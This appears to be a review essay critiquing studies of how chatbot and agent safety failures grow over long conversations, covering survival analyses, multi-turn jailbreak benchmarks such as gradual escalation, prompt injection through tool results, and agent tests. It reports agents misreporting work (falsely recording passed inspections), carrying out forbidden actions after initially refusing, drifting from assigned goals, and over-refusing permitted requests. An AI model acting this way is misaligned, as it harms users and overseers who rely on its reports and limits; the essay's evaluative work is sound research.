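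A test of the Cox model's proportional hazards assumption found that the effect of sudden changes between user messages varied over the conversation (p = 0.032 in the basic model). The interactions between drift and chatbot violated the assumption more strongly (p = 0.003). Because a Cox model allows any baseline hazard, these results show only that a covariate matters more at some turns than at others, not that the risk accelerates as a conversation goes on, as Li and colleagues concluded. They also used the violations to explain why accelerated failure time models predict better. But the Weibull model, which is one of those models, assumes proportional hazards too, so a violation can't explain why it beat the Cox model.

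Apart from a calculation error, the gap more likely comes from the models' different inputs. The Cox equations use the value of drift at each turn, whereas the accelerated failure time models use one summary of drift per conversation. If that summary covers only the turns up to the first failure, it contains information about when the failure happened, and the C-index would overstate how well the model could predict failures in advance.

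Li and colleagues also suggest using a lightweight accelerated failure time model to monitor live conversations, so the software could change the subject or bring in a person before the chatbot fails. A high C-index doesn't show how many false alarms such a monitor would raise.

Its usefulness would also depend on how common failures are. Suppose it raised an alert in 75% of the conversations that went on to fail and in 20% of those that did not. If 10% of conversations fail, fewer than one alert in three would be correct. If 1% fail, about one in 27 would be correct. A developer might accept this if an alert triggered only a quick second check, but not if it ended the conversation.

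### Does accumulated drift protect?

*Time-To-Inconsistency* makes the surprising claim that gradual topic drift is highly protective. Li and colleagues convert each user message into a vector representing its meaning, and measure the distance between consecutive messages as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Cumulative drift is the running sum of these distances. In the Cox model with separate effects for each chatbot, large jumps between messages went with a higher hazard, with hazard ratios from about 1.2 for Gemini to 4.6 for GPT-4o. Greater cumulative drift went with a lower hazard, with ratios between about 0.2 and 0.8. Li and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that has stayed consistent through several shifts may have adapted to them.

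A running sum can only grow, so conversations that survive longer accumulate more drift, as in the transplant example. The Cox equations use the sum at each turn, which avoids the simplest form of this artefact if the code does the same. The accelerated failure time models use one summary per conversation, so the artefact can still affect them.

Even a correct Cox analysis can produce a false protective effect if the model can defend its answers to some questions more easily than others. Suppose that in half of 1,000 conversations the model knows the answer well and never fails, and in the other half it is fragile. At turn one, half of each group gets a message that jumps far from the question, which makes 60% of the fragile conversations fail. The rest get a milder message, which makes 20% of the fragile ones fail. At turn two, every conversation gets the milder message.

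After the jump, 350 conversations survive, 100 of them fragile. After the milder message, 450 survive, 200 of them fragile. The hazard at turn two is therefore 5.7% in the group with more accumulated drift and 8.9% in the group with less, a ratio of 0.64. That is well within the range that Li and colleagues found, even though past drift does not lower the risk in this example and the difference arises only because the jump removed more of the fragile conversations.

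Statisticians can allow for this with a frailty term, a random multiplier that represents each conversation's unmeasured fragility. The paper's basic Cox model has one, but the equation for the model with separate drift effects, which produced these hazard ratios, does not.

The two drift measures also overlap, because cumulative drift includes the latest jump. The full effect of a jump on the next reply is therefore the product of both hazard ratios. For GPT-4o, those ratios are 4.6 and a value between 0.2 and 0.8, which gives a product between 0.9 and 3.7. The paper's description of sudden shifts as catastrophic may therefore also be too strong. If the ratios are per unit of cosine distance, as the equations imply, even a ratio of 4.6 would mean that a small jump of 0.1 raises the hazard by only about 17%.

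The paper's risk groups don't support the claim either. High-risk conversations had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with more than 7.8 for low-risk ones. The paper defines the high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift, which would mean that conversations with more drift failed sooner. But the medians differ between statistical models, and they would be identical if drift alone had defined the groups. The groups were more likely defined by each model's predicted risk, in which case the comparison shows that the models can rank conversations but provides no evidence about drift.

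The benchmark also probably contains no topic drift. Every conversation is about one multiple-choice question, and the follow-ups are eight stock messages. In *Firm or Fickle?*, the user either repeats one of them throughout or sends all eight in random order. The distance between two messages therefore reflects how differently two stock phrases are worded, and the survival models have no covariate for which message the user has just sent. A message that names a specific wrong answer may be both further in wording from the others and harder to resist.

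Li, Miao and colleagues found that accuracy stayed fairly stable when the user repeated one message, but Claude's and Qwen's accuracy fell sharply when the messages varied. This fits the claim that abrupt changes are harmful, but varied messages also give the user more chances to find one that works. A better test would randomly assign conversations to gradual or abrupt changes of subject, with equally persuasive messages in both groups, and compare the survival curves.

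### Repeated attempts at a harmful request

Topol took 60 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection of prompts for safety tests, and sent each one unchanged to three small open models. A request counted as successful when the model gave direct help or the specific steps needed to carry it out. Topol stopped trying each request at the first success or after ten attempts, and treated requests that never succeeded as censored.

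| Model | Succeeded by attempt 5, of 60 | Succeeded by attempt 10, of 60 | Shape of the hazard, as Topol describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini (Microsoft) | 26 | 31 | Falling |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 5 | 6 | Roughly constant |
| Qwen3 4B (Alibaba) | 2 | 4 | Roughly constant |

Phi-3 Mini's survival curve drops steeply and then flattens. The model failed on 26 of 60 requests in the first five attempts, but on only five of the remaining 34 in the next five. A log-rank test, which compares whole survival curves, found a clear difference between Phi-3 Mini and both other models (p < 0.0001), but no significant difference between Llama and Qwen (p = 0.48). The other two models had only six and four failures, far too few to show that their hazard is constant.

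Topol treats attempts as repeated samples of the reply to a single message, so the chance of success for a given request should be the same on every attempt. Phi-3 Mini's falling hazard most likely occurs because the easiest requests succeed first. The results by category also suggest this, since the model complied with 16 of 20 requests for misinformation but only five of 20 about illegal activities. Topol instead describes the early failures as a window in which the model's safeguards weaken, and suggests closer monitoring or resetting the context during it, although repeated samples of a single reply have no accumulated context to reset.

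Topol's median times to failure also need careful interpretation. The median for Llama 3.2 is two attempts, although 90% of the requests never succeeded. A Kaplan–Meier curve that stays above 50% has no median, so two attempts can only be the median for the six requests that succeeded.

The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, disagreed with human labels on 17.1% of 749 test cases and gave no clear verdict on another 6.4%. Llama 3.2 had six failures in roughly 560 attempts, so a judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 100 could have produced nearly all of them. Phi-3 Mini failed much too often for such errors to explain its results. Its high failure rate is the most secure result in the study, but it comes from a single small model. It also shows only how many tries an attacker needs, not how conversations change with length.

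### Agents that take a reward early

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* adapts the marshmallow test, an experiment on self-control in children. At each of 20 steps, an agent can take one marshmallow, which ends the trial, or wait. If it waits to the end, it gets two. The researchers ran 84,540 trials on eight models and varied whether agents could see each other's choices, which persona the prompt assigned, and whether agents had to question themselves before deciding.

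On average, 6.2% of agents took the marshmallow at the first opportunity and 17.6% had taken it by the end, so the survival curve falls steeply at the start and slowly afterwards. The paper also reports a median time of 17 steps among agents that failed. This can't be right, because the average time under observation would then be above 17 steps, and the published average is 16.47.

The models followed three patterns that aren't visible in the pooled curve. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard. For DeepSeek 3.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the hazard spiked in the first few steps and there was little risk afterwards. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, a coding model from the French company Mistral, it spiked early and rose again from about step 14.

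Some of these groups are better supported than others. The researchers analyzed 4,545 failures by Gemini but only 15 by GPT-4o mini, which is too few to establish a pattern across turns. They also classified Alibaba's Qwen3 235B as flat in one place and early-spike in another.

The late rise in Llama and Devstral is the most interesting result for long sessions. Sorting would push the average hazard down, so something about the later steps seems to raise the risk. However, the prompt at every step includes how many of the 20 minutes have passed, so the agent may be responding to the clock rather than to its own earlier replies. Giving some agents a false step count, or none, would help separate the two effects.

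The personas had the largest effects. In a discrete-time regression, playing a child multiplied the odds of taking the marshmallow at a given step by 8.65 compared with playing an adult, and playing an elderly person multiplied them by 5.60. Telling the agent that it craved marshmallows roughly quadrupled the odds compared with saying nothing about its tastes. Requiring agents to question themselves raised the odds by 10%. Without the personas, almost every agent waited to the end, so most of these failures came from the roles the researchers assigned, not from the length of the run.

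The regression assumes that each odds ratio is the same at every step. But in the early-spike models, the child and craving personas mainly enlarged the initial spike. The figure of 8.65 may therefore combine a very large effect at the start with a much smaller one later, so it would be unwise to use it to predict the hazard at step 20.

The selection that complicates the drift result is also visible in the group setting, where agents could see what share of their peers had already taken the marshmallow. That share can never fall within a group, but its average among the remaining agents sometimes did, because agents who had seen many peers give in were more likely to have left the test themselves. They may not have been imitating their peers, since seeing other agents' choices had almost no effect on the hazard overall (odds ratio 0.99). Agents in the same group may instead have shared a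 persona that made all of them likely to give in.

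## Chatbot tests in which a user keeps pushing

Most direct measurements of safety failures over several turns come from tests with a hostile user, usually a second language model instructed to obtain a forbidden reply. Most of these tests find more failures after several turns than after one. Their results differ on how large the rise is, how long it continues and which models it affects, partly because the simulated users differ in what they can do.

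### Gradual escalation

In a gradual escalation, the user starts with acceptable requests and moves toward a forbidden one in small steps. Each message builds on the model's previous reply, so the user may never have to state the goal, and a filter that checks one message at a time may find nothing wrong. Jamil and Schmitt wrote all the user messages for TAF-MED in advance, but a researcher can't do that when the messages depend on the replies, so a person or a program has to play the user.

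Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) of Microsoft described this approach, which they called Crescendo, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. Working by hand, with up to four attempts per task, they got chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta to carry out nearly all of ten forbidden tasks. They then used a language model to play the user. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which the data company Scale AI hired expert human testers to attack models protected by four published defenses. The testers succeeded on more than 70% of the test objectives, while automated single-turn attacks had single-digit success rates against the same defenses. The published collection has 537 successful conversations with about five user messages each.

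Scale AI's comparison changed both the number of turns and the attacker, replacing a program with a person. A later Microsoft study, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), kept the attacker automated and found a similar gap. One defense let through an average of 3.8% of single-turn attacks in earlier tests, but 54.2% of automated escalations of up to ten turns. The automated judge's criteria did not always match the researchers' definition of success, so the researchers also carried out five attacks by hand to make sure that these met it.

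Extra turns alone may not help a hostile user much. *SoK* (2026), a survey with its own experiments on four models, found that a user who simply persisted did about as well as one who asked directly, while a user who escalated did better on every model.

### Conversations with 51 replies

Few tests use long conversations. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists five sets of test conversations, and four of them stop at ten turns or fewer. The fifth, from Scale AI, ranges from two turns to 34. In September 2026, Salmani and Lewis published a test with 51 model replies per conversation.

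The tests covered three open models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. The simulated user sought either medical advice that should come from a professional or information about building weapons. The same model played both the user and the assistant, with different instructions for each role. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled every reply as safe or unsafe.

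In the short test, Salmani and Lewis followed every branch of a conversation. The assistant wrote two replies to the opening message, the user wrote two follow-ups to each, and so on to depth 11, which is the assistant's sixth reply because depth counts both sides' messages. Each tree contains 2,048 complete conversations, and they built ten trees for each model and objective. Because the number of branches doubles with every message, the long test instead sampled single paths, with 2,500 conversations per model and objective, each running to depth 101.

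| Model | Objective | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply (depth 11) | Safe at 51st reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

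The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the start to 38–61% at depth 11 and 15–44% at depth 101. On average, it dropped by 47 percentage points over the first five replies after the opening one, and by another 19 over the next 45.

Subtracting these figures from 100% gives failure rates, not hazards. The final column shows that at least 56% to 85% of the long conversations had failed at some point. That share could be much higher if many conversations went back and forth between safe and unsafe replies.

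If conversations never recovered after their first failure, the shares in the table would be points on a survival curve. The hazard would then average about 12% per reply up to the sixth reply and about 1% per reply after that. A researcher extrapolating from the first six replies would have expected almost no safe replies at the 51st. If conversations do recover, the published rates can't show how the hazard changed.

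The first-turn figures are uncertain because they rest on only 20 replies for each model and objective, two from each of ten trees. Even if all 20 were safe, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%. This uncertainty is much too small to explain the later decline, but the test can't show how safe the models were at the start.

Using one model for both roles also makes the models hard to compare, since a steep decline could occur because a model resists poorly or because it attacks well. Salmani and Lewis did not set out to rank the models, and they describe the study as a proof of concept.

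Salmani and Lewis also labeled the simulated user's messages. As the long conversations went on, a growing share of these messages were labeled safe, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. They take this as a sign that the assistant was responding to the whole conversation and not only to the latest message, but they point out that a harmlessly worded follow-up can still pursue a harmful goal. The judge could also have made the replies appear to worsen, since an increasingly hostile conversation could make it more likely to label the same reply unsafe. No human checked the labels.

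### Scripted conversations of one to eight turns

Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMT*, measured shorter conversations on many more models. They collected 2,000 harmful requests, each with an image, and used commercial models to write dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns for each. They tested 17 models that accept both images and text. The table gives the range of attack success rates across these models and an unweighted average of the published figures.

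| Turns | Lowest model | Average | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 19.0% | 41.4% |
| 2 | 19.1% | 33.2% | 47.2% |
| 4 | 30.2% | 43.7% | 54.1% |
| 6 | 35.3% | 44.7% | 51.5% |
| 8 | 42.2% | 49.1% | 57.1% |

The biggest increase came with the second turn, and the average hardly changed between four and six turns. Five models did slightly better at six turns than at four, but the largest improvement was 2.6 points, which could easily be chance with 2,000 dialogues at each length. As in CompanionSafe, each length has its own dialogues, so the figures are not cumulative.

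SafeMT's dialogues include the assistant's replies, and the researchers edited out refusals. By the eighth turn, the model under test has a history of cooperative replies that it did not write. Even if the model would have refused at turn two, that refusal can't affect the rest of the conversation, so the failure rates at later turns probably overstate how often it would fail in a live one. On the other hand, the script can't adapt to a model's weaknesses, as a live attacker would.

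The way Zhu and colleagues chose the requests may also exaggerate the rise. Three models had already blocked some of the 2,000 requests as single messages, and two of those models were among the 17 tested. This selection lowers the rate at turn one without making the longer dialogues safer. The judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with human labels on 89% of a sample of 150 replies per model.

Training can lower these curves. The training method in *SaFeR-Steer* reduced the attack success rate at every SafeMT dialogue length in a test on models with three billion parameters.

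### Fifteen commercial models

In *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), Cisco tested 15 more recent closed commercial models. It sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran a total of 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn attack |
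|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning (xAI) | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning (xAI) | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.05% | 7.89% |

All three Amazon models did better under multi-turn attack than on single prompts, but the two tests differed in more than length. Many of the single prompts were already disguised, for example by impersonation or rewording, and Cisco deliberately included ones with high success rates. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of adding turns. Conley and Chang also don't break the results down by turn, so their figures can't be used to tell whether risk keeps rising.

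Turning on reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before it replies, roughly halved the multi-turn attack success rate for Grok 4.1 Fast. The results also suggest that newer models handle gradual escalation better than other attack strategies. Gradual escalation had the lowest average success rate of the five strategies (20.04%), and role-play had the highest (29.89%).

Small differences between models mean little here, so the eight models with the lowest attack success rates, between 7.89% and 16.20%, are hard to put in order. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points for GPT-5.4. But these attacks were grouped into about 97 conversations per model, and if attacks in the same conversation tended to succeed or fail together, the margin could be as wide as nine points.

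Cisco also has a commercial interest in the results. In its summary, it argues that companies need protection outside the model and mentions its own product, AI Defense. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would normally have, which makes outside protection look more necessary. Their data don't depend on that conclusion, but nobody outside Cisco labeled the outcomes.

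### Rankings at one turn and at many

A model's rank on single messages only roughly predicts its rank in longer conversations. In SafeMT, the rank correlation between the one-turn and eight-turn results is about 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. Llama 3.2 90B had the lowest attack success rate at both lengths, but Gemma 3 4B went from tenth lowest to highest. In Cisco's tests, Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest attack success rate on single prompts and the lowest in multi-turn attacks.

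*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) gives the clearest example of two models that start with similar failure rates and then diverge. For each of 466 medical requests, GPT-4o mini wrote three follow-up messages, choosing its tactics after reading the replies. At turn one, GPT-4.1 mini failed 34.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 31.8%, a difference well within chance. By turn four, GPT-4.1 mini's failure rate had risen to 78.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's had fallen to 4.1%.

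A rise in the average across many kinds of attack can come mostly from one of them. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of AI agents that authorize payments, recorded ten forbidden transfers in about 36,600 single-turn attempts and 130 in about 34,900 multi-turn attempts, a fourteenfold increase in the rate. But 112 of the 130 came from a single type of attack. With that type excluded, the rate only doubled, based on just nine single-turn transfers and 18 multi-turn ones.

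### Where the curves flatten or recover

In MultiTurnPSB, GPT-4.1 mini's failure rate rose from 34.8% at turn one to 77.7% at turn two and then barely changed. But the failures kept getting more severe. The number of replies with the worst possible score rose from 13 at turn one to 23, 34 and 38 over the next three turns. A flat failure rate can therefore hide growing harm if the judge's threshold for failure is low.

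Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate against the same attacker fell over four turns, from 31.8% to 28.3%, 10.5% and then 4.1%. The model named the user's manipulation in 0.9% of first replies and 38.8% of fourth replies, so the longer history may have made the hostile intent easier to recognize. The attacker was weak, though, and about half of its second messages only restated the request. When Claude played both attacker and defender, the defender's failure rate was 49.4% at turn two.

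The later turns of that second experiment are unusable because the attacking model increasingly refused to take part. It refused in 7.9% of conversations at turn two and 53.9% at turn four, and the software passed each refusal to the defender as if the user had written it. Judged by failure rates alone, the defender would have appeared to recover. Sheoran and Hao found the problem by checking the attacker's messages, which is sensible in any long test with a simulated user.

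Success in the first few turns is common in automated tests, but it doesn't always mean that the hazard falls. *PsychoPass* (2026) ran 7,525 gradual escalations against four open models, with a limit of eight turns. Overall, 69.6% succeeded, ranging from 48% to 81% by model, and the successful ones took an average of 3.3 turns. A constant hazard of about 14% per turn would produce the same overall rate, with successes averaging 3.7 turns. The actual hazard was probably a little higher early on, but a constant hazard would produce most of the concentration of successes in early turns.

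Every unsuccessful attack in PsychoPass lasted the full eight turns, because the software stopped only when it succeeded or ran out of turns. A simple correlation between conversation length and model failure would therefore make long conversations look safe only because of this stopping rule.

Some attacks also succeed early against newer models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one automated method succeeded 477 times against Claude Fable 5, and 247 of those successes came at its first step. These steps are successive refinements of an attack, not turns in a growing conversation, so they measure how quickly repeated attempts stop producing new successes.

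### From hostile users to ordinary ones

A test with a hostile user estimates the chance of failure when someone is trying to cause one. To estimate how often sessions fail in ordinary use, a developer would also need to know what share of sessions have a hostile user. If one session in 1,000 has a hostile user who succeeds 25% of the time, hostile users cause failures in 0.025% of all sessions. A failure rate of 0.1% in the remaining sessions would cause about four times as many failures.

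Users without bad intentions can also see more failures as they keep talking. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) simulated people whose first request looks harmful but who have a legitimate purpose, such as a marketing student asking about impersonation on social media. In most conversations, the user goes on to explain that purpose. The researchers report conversations of four to 12 turns, but they evidently counted both sides' messages, because the totals average four model replies per conversation.

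For all 14 models, the share of conversations with a harmful reply was higher over the whole conversation than at the first turn. It rose from 7.9% to 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 4.3% to 22.4% for GPT-5.4, and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. The rank correlation between the first-turn and whole-conversation shares is about 0.64. The whole-conversation share includes the first turn, so some rise is inevitable. But the average harm score rose less when users only pushed back, repeated themselves or made small talk, which suggests that the explanations contributed.

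Some of these replies may not be failures. The judge, GPT-5.2, scored harmfulness on a five-point scale, and information that would be harmful in general may be a reasonable answer to someone with a legitimate need for it. But a model cannot verify a user's explanation, and a hostile user could give the same one.

The effect of conversation length also seems to depend on the subject. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a child-safety test, several models' replies got worse with successive follow-up questions about subjects such as self-harm, sex and health. On harmless questions, quality mostly stayed flat or improved. This fits the idea that long conversations are riskier mainly when they stay on sensitive subjects. If so, a test covering only such subjects would overstate the effect of length on everyday chats.

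Simulated users also behave differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on customer-service tasks. On an index of similarity to real users' behavior, the best simulator scored 76.0 and humans scored 92.7. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate could vary by up to nine points depending on which model played the user. Neither study involved hostile users, so the size of the error in safety tests is unknown. Simulations could understate the risk, since a real attacker may be more inventive, or overstate it, since most real people would give up long before the fiftieth message.

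Finished products add protections that many of these tests leave out. Sheoran and Hao tested models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, the safety instructions in its chat product improved the handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Multi-turn behavior was otherwise in line with that of the earlier Opus 4.8. Rates measured without a system prompt therefore apply better to software built directly on a model without such instructions than to a company's own chatbot.

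## Tests of agents on long tasks

An agent that gives way to a persistent user can send out a confidential file, approve a payment or delete records, whereas a chatbot that does so produces harmful text.

### What changes when the model acts

Turn count is a poor guide to how many chances an agent had to do harm. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested tool-using agents in simulated workplaces. Runs averaged 14.7 turns, but the average number of tool calls per run ranged from 4.5 to 23 depending on the type of attack.

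Every tool result also becomes part of the model's input, so whoever wrote a web page or file that an agent opens can try to give the agent instructions. In BLINDSPOT, such attacks led GPT-4o to take a forbidden action in 24% of runs, compared with 20% for gradual pressure from the user.

Tool results can also contain warnings that the agent later ignores. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, describe an agent that handled building permits. In its first turn, the agent checked the records, which showed that a fire-safety reinspection was still pending. The user kept pressing it to advance the permit, and in turn three the agent recorded that all inspections had passed and closed out the permit.

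An agent can also do harm through a series of actions that look acceptable one at a time. Suppose an office assistant may share a confidential report outside the company only with a manager's approval. Its rules allow it to read the report, check the approval and draft the message. If the approval then expires, sending the message is a violation, but a judge who sees only that step can't tell. Against every model in BLINDSPOT, attacks that combined several tools were more successful than the other four groups of attacks, and their unsafe rate for GPT-4o was 28%. When Asif and colleagues used a text-only version, in which actions left no lasting changes in the workplace, GPT-4o's overall unsafe rate fell from 22% to 15%.

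Judges therefore have to look at what the agent did as well as what it wrote. Asif and colleagues check the tool calls and the resulting state of the simulated workplace, ask language models about anything these leave unclear, and send disputed cases to people. Judging by the final reply alone would have missed 22% of the unsafe runs. Because that figure takes the full procedure's labels as correct, it doesn't measure the procedure's accuracy.

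BLINDSPOT and ForesightSafety-SAGE measure misbehavior by counting forbidden actions, although some of the failures they count are closer to carelessness. Vending-Bench has much longer runs, but it measures competence, as METR's task-success curves do, by scoring how much money an agent makes.

### Unsafe actions by turn budget

BLINDSPOT has 35 scenarios in seven areas of work, including finance and customer service, and 22 types of attack. One language model plays the user and another is the agent under test. A run is unsafe if the agent carries out or enables an action that the scenario's policy forbids at that moment. The unsafe rate is the share of hostile runs that are unsafe, so it is cumulative, like an attack success rate.

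Asif and colleagues tested 13 models with budgets of one, four and eight turns, and at full length.

| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% |
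| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% |
| Average of all 13 | 5.8% | 11.8% | 17.0% | 22.2% |

The average rate almost quadrupled between one turn and full length. The strongest models' rates stayed low throughout and are based on very few failures. The dataset has more than 2,500 runs, or roughly 190 per model if they are evenly divided, so GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 0% to 2% would be about four runs at most.

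The paper's timing data suggest that the hazard rises over a run. Among 16 unsafe runs that Asif and colleagues examined, no agent failed in the first four turns, half had failed by turn 11, and the last failed at turn 19. If the table's four columns were points on one cumulative curve, the hazard would instead fall steeply. For GPT-4o, it would be 5% at the first turn, about 2% per turn up to turn eight and about 1% per turn after that. In the table, a budget of four turns produces about half of the full-length failures.

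The likely reason is that the simulated user plans for a known number of turns. In 14 of the 22 attack types, the user works in stages, and only three types rely on a single move. A user with four turns has to move faster than a user with 15. If so, the columns describe attacks run at different paces rather than one attack stopped at different points, and a hazard can't be calculated from them. Sixteen runs are also a small sample of the more than 500 unsafe runs in the dataset.

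The timing of the forbidden request also affects how to interpret the rise in failures. An agent can hardly fail before someone asks it to do something forbidden, so a late failure may show only that the request came late. To find out whether the agent becomes less careful as the task goes on, a researcher would have to make the same request at turn 2 in some runs and at turn 12 in others.

The risk is concentrated in particular combinations of scenario and attack. Asif and colleagues ran each combination up to ten times and measured the share with at least one unsafe run. For GPT-4o, the share was 23% after one run and 51% after ten. It would have reached about 93% if every combination had carried the same risk. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share rose from 3% to 11%, compared with the 26% expected under equal risk. Extrapolating from the average rate would therefore overstate how many combinations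 produce an unsafe run.

Some agents refused at first and gave in later. Among runs in which the model initially refused, 27% ended in an unsafe action for GPT-4o and 60% for Mistral Large 3. The equivalent figures for the strongest models are unreliable. For four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, the published share of runs that went from refusal to an unsafe action is higher than the share with any unsafe action, which is impossible if both shares describe the same runs.

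An agent can also keep its unsafe rate down by refusing too much. To check for this, Asif and colleagues built matching scenarios in which the rules permitted the request. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 74% of these and Llama 3.3 70B completed 98%, although their unsafe rates were only three percentage points apart.

### A user who reads the replies

To find out how much of the risk depends on the user's skill, Asif and colleagues also tested a simulated user that could not see the agent's previous reply. Every model had a lower unsafe rate with this user. The rate fell from 22% to 11% for GPT-4o, from 41% to 25% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 58% to 37% for Mistral Large 3. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest relative drop, from 4% to 1%, but a few runs could account for it.

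Averaged over the 13 models, the unsafe rate was 5.8% with one turn, 12.5% in full-length runs against the user who could not adapt, and 22.2% against the user who could. Extra turns roughly doubled the risk even when the user ignored the replies, and adapting to the replies accounted for about 60% of the total rise. This split is approximate because one-turn attacks differ from longer ones in more than length.

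*SoK* found almost no gain from simple persistence in its chatbot experiments. BLINDSPOT's non-adaptive user probably gains something because it still works through the stages of an attack rather than just repeating a request.

### The same scenarios at four and ten turns

Jia and colleagues tested the effect of a longer turn budget more directly. Their main test covered 12 models on 1,072 scenarios, with at most four turns per run. GPT-5.4 both played a user who pressured the agent and judged the runs. On average, 47.1% of runs were unsafe.

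The researchers then ran each of 180 scenarios, spread over five models, once with a four-turn budget and once with a ten-turn budget, for a total of 360 runs. Both runs of a scenario used the same model, model instructions and settings for the simulated user. A run could end early if it reached a natural stopping point.

| Risk category | Scenarios | Unsafe, four turns | Unsafe, ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
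| Long-Horizon Instability | 35 | 22 (62.9%) | 28 (80.0%) |
| Objective Drift | 35 | 22 (62.9%) | 22 (62.9%) |
| The other 14 categories | 110 | 34 (30.9%) | 39 (35.5%) |
| All | 180 | 78 (43.3%) | 89 (49.4%) |

The overall rise of 6.1 points is only just statistically significant (p = 0.035). Jia and colleagues used McNemar's test, which depends only on the pairs whose outcome changed. A net change of 11 with this p-value implies that 17 scenarios became unsafe with the longer turn budget and six became safe. More turns can't undo an unsafe action, so those six changes must come from variation between runs. Running the four-turn version twice would have shown how many outcomes change by chance.

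Six of the 11 additional unsafe runs fell in Long-Horizon Instability, where agents typically skipped consistency checks after small errors had built up. In this category, six scenarios became unsafe and none became safe (p = 0.031). However, Jia and colleagues included extra scenarios from this category and from Objective Drift because they expected both to be sensitive to length. If all 16 categories counted equally, the overall rate would rise from about 35% to 40%, and roughly four-fifths of the rise would come from the 14 categories other than these two. The increase in those 14, five runs in 110, is not statistically significant by itself. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that instability, the category closest to incompetence, gets worse with a longer budget, and weak evidence about everything else.

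The timing of failures in the main test also leaves open whether risk rises with turn count. Jia and colleagues examined 170 unsafe runs and found that 54.7% of the failures began in the first two turns, which they take to mean that many failures emerge before extended interaction. But the test had a four-turn limit, so an even spread would put half of the failures in the first two turns anyway.

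The judge, GPT-5.4, is another source of uncertainty. In a check of 160 four-turn runs, pairs of human annotators agreed on 80% of the labels, and where they agreed, GPT-5.4 gave the same label 85% of the time. The check did not cover ten-turn runs. If GPT-5.4 is more likely to flag longer transcripts, some of the rise could come from the judge.

The absolute rates of unsafe behavior in these tests don't transfer well from one to the other. Both tests included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, with opposite results. In BLINDSPOT, Haiku was unsafe in 41% of hostile runs and Llama in 7%. In ForesightSafety-SAGE, Haiku's rate was below 10% and Llama's was above 80%. The tests use different scenarios, simulated users and rules for what counts as unsafe, and these choices evidently affect the rates more than a few extra turns do.

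### Goal drift and forgotten instructions

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. The Objective Drift scenarios test something close to it and showed no difference between budgets, with 22 of 35 runs unsafe at both. With only 35 pairs, the test could easily miss a rise of a few percentage points.

The drift in these scenarios also tended to start early. In eight of the 13 drift failures that Jia and colleagues examined, the unsafe behavior began in the first two turns. In one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 was supposed to recommend inexpensive headsets for a support team, but when the user argued for a premium brand, the agent adopted that goal in its first reply. This result doesn't show whether agents lose sight of a goal on their own over hundreds of steps.

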